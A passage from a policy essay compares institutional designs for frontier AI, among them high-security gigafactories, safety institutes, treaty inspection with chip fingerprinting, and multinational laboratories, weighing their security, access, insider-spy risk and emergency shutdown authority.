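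Some of The Future Society's other recommendations would suit only the ordinary gigafactories. It wants gigafactories to connect with each other and with private clouds, serve many customers if necessary, and sell spare capacity for short jobs that the operator can interrupt. A site at SL5 could do almost none of this. If such a site cost €4.3 billion, a seventh of the total, and its equipment lasted four years, leaving half of it idle would waste more than €500 million a year. Governments would therefore have to guarantee the site's income, which they could do by treating part of its capacity as a strategic reserve, one of the uses The Future Society suggests for spare chips.

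An operator that rents computing to customers also has less control over the work than a laboratory does. It could cut the power, but encryption that protects a customer's model from the operator's staff would also prevent them from seeing what the model was doing. Unless the contract let an independent inspector examine a run, the operator might have to choose between shutting down every customer and shutting down none.

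### A safety institute that leaves the weights with developers

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes an international "AI Safety Project". Like CERN, it would bring many researchers together and give them more resources than a university could. They would study AI safety using models that companies agreed to let them examine. The UK's AI Security Institute already does some of this work at national level.

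An institute that only queries models needs far less protection against theft. It still has to contain the models it tests, as the British institute's accident in July 2026 showed, and guard its findings about dangerous capabilities. But it doesn't need a giant site, and a spy on its staff could not steal the weights. This is a large advantage for a group of countries that don't fully trust each other.

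The disadvantage is that the institute depends on developers for access to their models. A developer can refuse access, or its government can tell it to, as the White House briefly did with the British institute in September. Ho and colleagues also warn that an international project could take safety researchers away from the companies that build the models, where their work may have more effect. An institute that finds a serious danger can warn the developer and the public, but it can't stop a training run unless a government gives it the legal power to do so.

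Juijn and colleagues want their upper tier to include a unit for reporting dangers, which would face a similar limit. It would be independent of regulators so that companies could report their own mistakes without fear of punishment. The unit might hear about more dangers this way, but it would have to rely on others to act on them.

For research that needs the weights, the institute could send a few people to work inside a developer's enclave, but the developer's country would probably decide whom to clear. Researchers from that country's rivals would be the least likely to get in.

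### A treaty and inspectors

A shared laboratory can make its own models secure, but it has no authority over a company or country that stays outside. Some people argue that countries should start with a treaty that sets limits and a way to check them. Ho and colleagues describe an organisation that would set standards for advanced AI and could monitor whether countries met them. The closest parallel is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material into weapons.

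Inspectors can count chips but not copies of a model. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights in their memory and that developers keep records of their training runs. Inspectors would then take some of the chips and check whether the fingerprints match the declared runs.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a company secretly used 1% of the chips at a site for a forbidden run, inspectors who examined n chips at random would have a 1 − 0.99^n chance of finding at least one of those used. For a sample of 300 chips, that chance would be about 95%. This assumes that every chip used in the forbidden run kept a fingerprint that nobody had tampered with. It also assumes that the inspectors knew about the site, so they would need records of who bought the chips.

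Inspectors may detect a violation but be unable to stop it. North Korea expelled IAEA inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The IAEA can report a country to the United Nations Security Council, but other governments have to decide what to do. An AI treaty would need agreed penalties, such as an end to chip sales, that take effect quickly, because a training run can finish in a few months.

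Inspectors can also be spies. In 1999 American officials told newspapers that the United States had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to gather its own intelligence. An inspector who entered a weight enclave with their own equipment would be an even greater risk. The treaty could limit inspectors to sealed instruments that both sides had examined, and let them see fingerprints of the weights but not the weights themselves.

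Countries could also have both a treaty and a laboratory. Brundage thinks that sharing the benefits of a merged project could persuade countries to join it, and that its technology might help enforce arms control agreements. A country that had to give up its own frontier project would probably accept the treaty more readily if it got reliable access to a shared one.

### The designs compared

The table compares the designs on five questions. Several proposals are still outlines, so some answers are inferred from a design's legal form or security level.

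| Design | Does it hold weights? | Who may enter? | Is it connected to outside networks? | What is published? | Who can stop the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Future AI Initiative | Yes, for models it trains | Its researchers and partners | Probably, if it uses shared public computers | Research results, under open science | Probably its director, and the assembly of members |
| Two-tier laboratory | Yes | Partners in the lower tier; mainly its own staff in the upper tier | Yes in the lower tier; under tight control in the upper tier | Most lower-tier work; less as a model's danger increases | The executive director day to day; member governments on major decisions |
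| Merged project | Yes, for the most capable models | Its staff and some visiting scientists | Through controlled interfaces, which may conflict with SL5 | How it makes decisions and handles safety; weaker models later | Undecided, with wider approval for riskier decisions |
| High-security gigafactory | Yes, for its customers | Vetted operators and customers | Not at SL5 | Whatever its customers choose | The operator, by cutting the power; customers, for their own runs |
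| Safety institute | Usually not | Its own vetted staff | Yes, to reach developers' models | Test results without dangerous details | The institute, for its own tests; the developer, by ending access |
| Treaty with inspectors | No | Inspectors, at other organisations' sites | Only for its own office work | Findings on whether countries comply | Member governments, through penalties |

The designs that would let the most outsiders work with advanced models would also require the institution to hold the weights, so wide access conflicts with security. A laboratory can reduce this conflict by giving outsiders older or weaker models, but these may not behave like the model people are worried about. A safety institute avoids most of the conflict by leaving the weights with the developer, but it can't offer its members the independence from foreign companies that many of them want.

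### Why a public host might be safer than a company

The realistic alternative to a public laboratory is a company with customers and competitors, not the perfectly guarded site that sceptics often use for comparison. A company that isolates its best models gives up the income from them, and one that stops a training run to investigate an alarm may lose its lead. A public host with secure funding could accept both losses.

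The Centre for Future Generations argues that non-profit status would shield European researchers from the pressure to "release or perish". A government also has a stronger reason to pay for security than a company does, because its citizens would bear most of the harm if someone stole a dangerous model.

A public host could also get help that companies would find hard to get. Security services can check an applicant against secret files, warn the host about a particular hacking group, and supply certified encryption equipment. Brundage suggests that the US National Security Agency could regularly attack a merged project's defences to find weaknesses. A public host may also already have guards and staff with security clearances, as Los Alamos did when it installed an OpenAI model.

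This argument is strong for a national laboratory with a fixed budget, but the European designs would reintroduce some commercial pressure. EFAI depends on private partners for a large share of its initial funding. The two-tier laboratory would sell licences and rent out spare chips. Petropoulos and colleagues would limit companies to an advisory role in its governance. That would help, but a company that pays for a programme can still threaten not to renew its funding.

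A publicly funded institution would also face deadlines, because ministers want results before an election or the next budget. Brundage proposes releasing useful products early, partly to keep political support. A director under that pressure might be as reluctant to stop a run as the head of a company. Governments could reduce the pressure by committing funds for many years and giving security a separate budget that the director could not spend on chips.

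Help from security services also depends on trust. An agency that has a secret source inside a hacking group will hesitate to warn a laboratory if the warning might reach 20 other governments. Brundage also warns that close involvement by security agencies could turn a global project into a tool of one state, or make it look like one. If other members suspected this, they might withdraw or start secret projects of their own.

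### Many members, many routes in

The strongest objection to a multinational host is that every new member adds a government that can place people inside, read protected information and take part in decisions. Suppose each member has a 1% chance per year of letting a spy through its vetting, independently of the others. The risk grows quickly with the number of members:

| Members with access to dangerous models | Chance of at least one spy in a year | Chance in ten years |
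|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 5 | 5% | 39% |
| 7, like EFAI | 7% | 51% |
| 33, if every EU and EEA country joined with the UK, Switzerland and Canada | 28% | 96% |

The 1% figure is only an example. A spy who passes vetting still has to defeat the two-person rule and the limits on outgoing data. Companies also employ people from many countries, but a company can refuse a foreign government's candidate without causing a diplomatic dispute, which may be difficult for a laboratory that belongs to that government.

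Tiered membership is the best answer to this part of the objection. If only five of 33 countries had access to the upper tier, the annual risk in the example would fall from 28% to 5%. The other 28 countries would still share the open research. But they would help pay for dangerous models they could not inspect, and the five would have to persuade them that the models were safe. Some countries would probably demand full access or pay much less, as partial members would in Petropoulos and colleagues' design.

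Shared control can also slow decisions. If a decision needs every member's consent, and each has a 95% chance of agreeing in time, seven members will all agree 70% of the time and 33 members only 18%. The Centre for Future Generations and Petropoulos et al. therefore reject consensus decision-making. Majority voting is faster, but a country that loses a vote about a dangerous model on its own territory may not accept the result.

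Agreement can take a long time, even among a few willing countries. EFAI's founders planned to launch it in the first quarter of 2026 but did so in December, at least eight months late. The capacity of the world's largest AI site would have more than doubled in that time at its recent growth rate.

Slow decisions are most dangerous in an emergency. One remedy would be to let the laboratory's head of security stop a run immediately and require the members' approval only to restart it. The members would then have time to argue while the model was switched off, though they would have to trust one person not to stop it for the wrong reasons. This would be better than letting any member stop the work for three days while the others investigated. If each of 33 members used that power once a year, the laboratory could lose 99 days, and a member with a rival project would have a good reason to use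 it.
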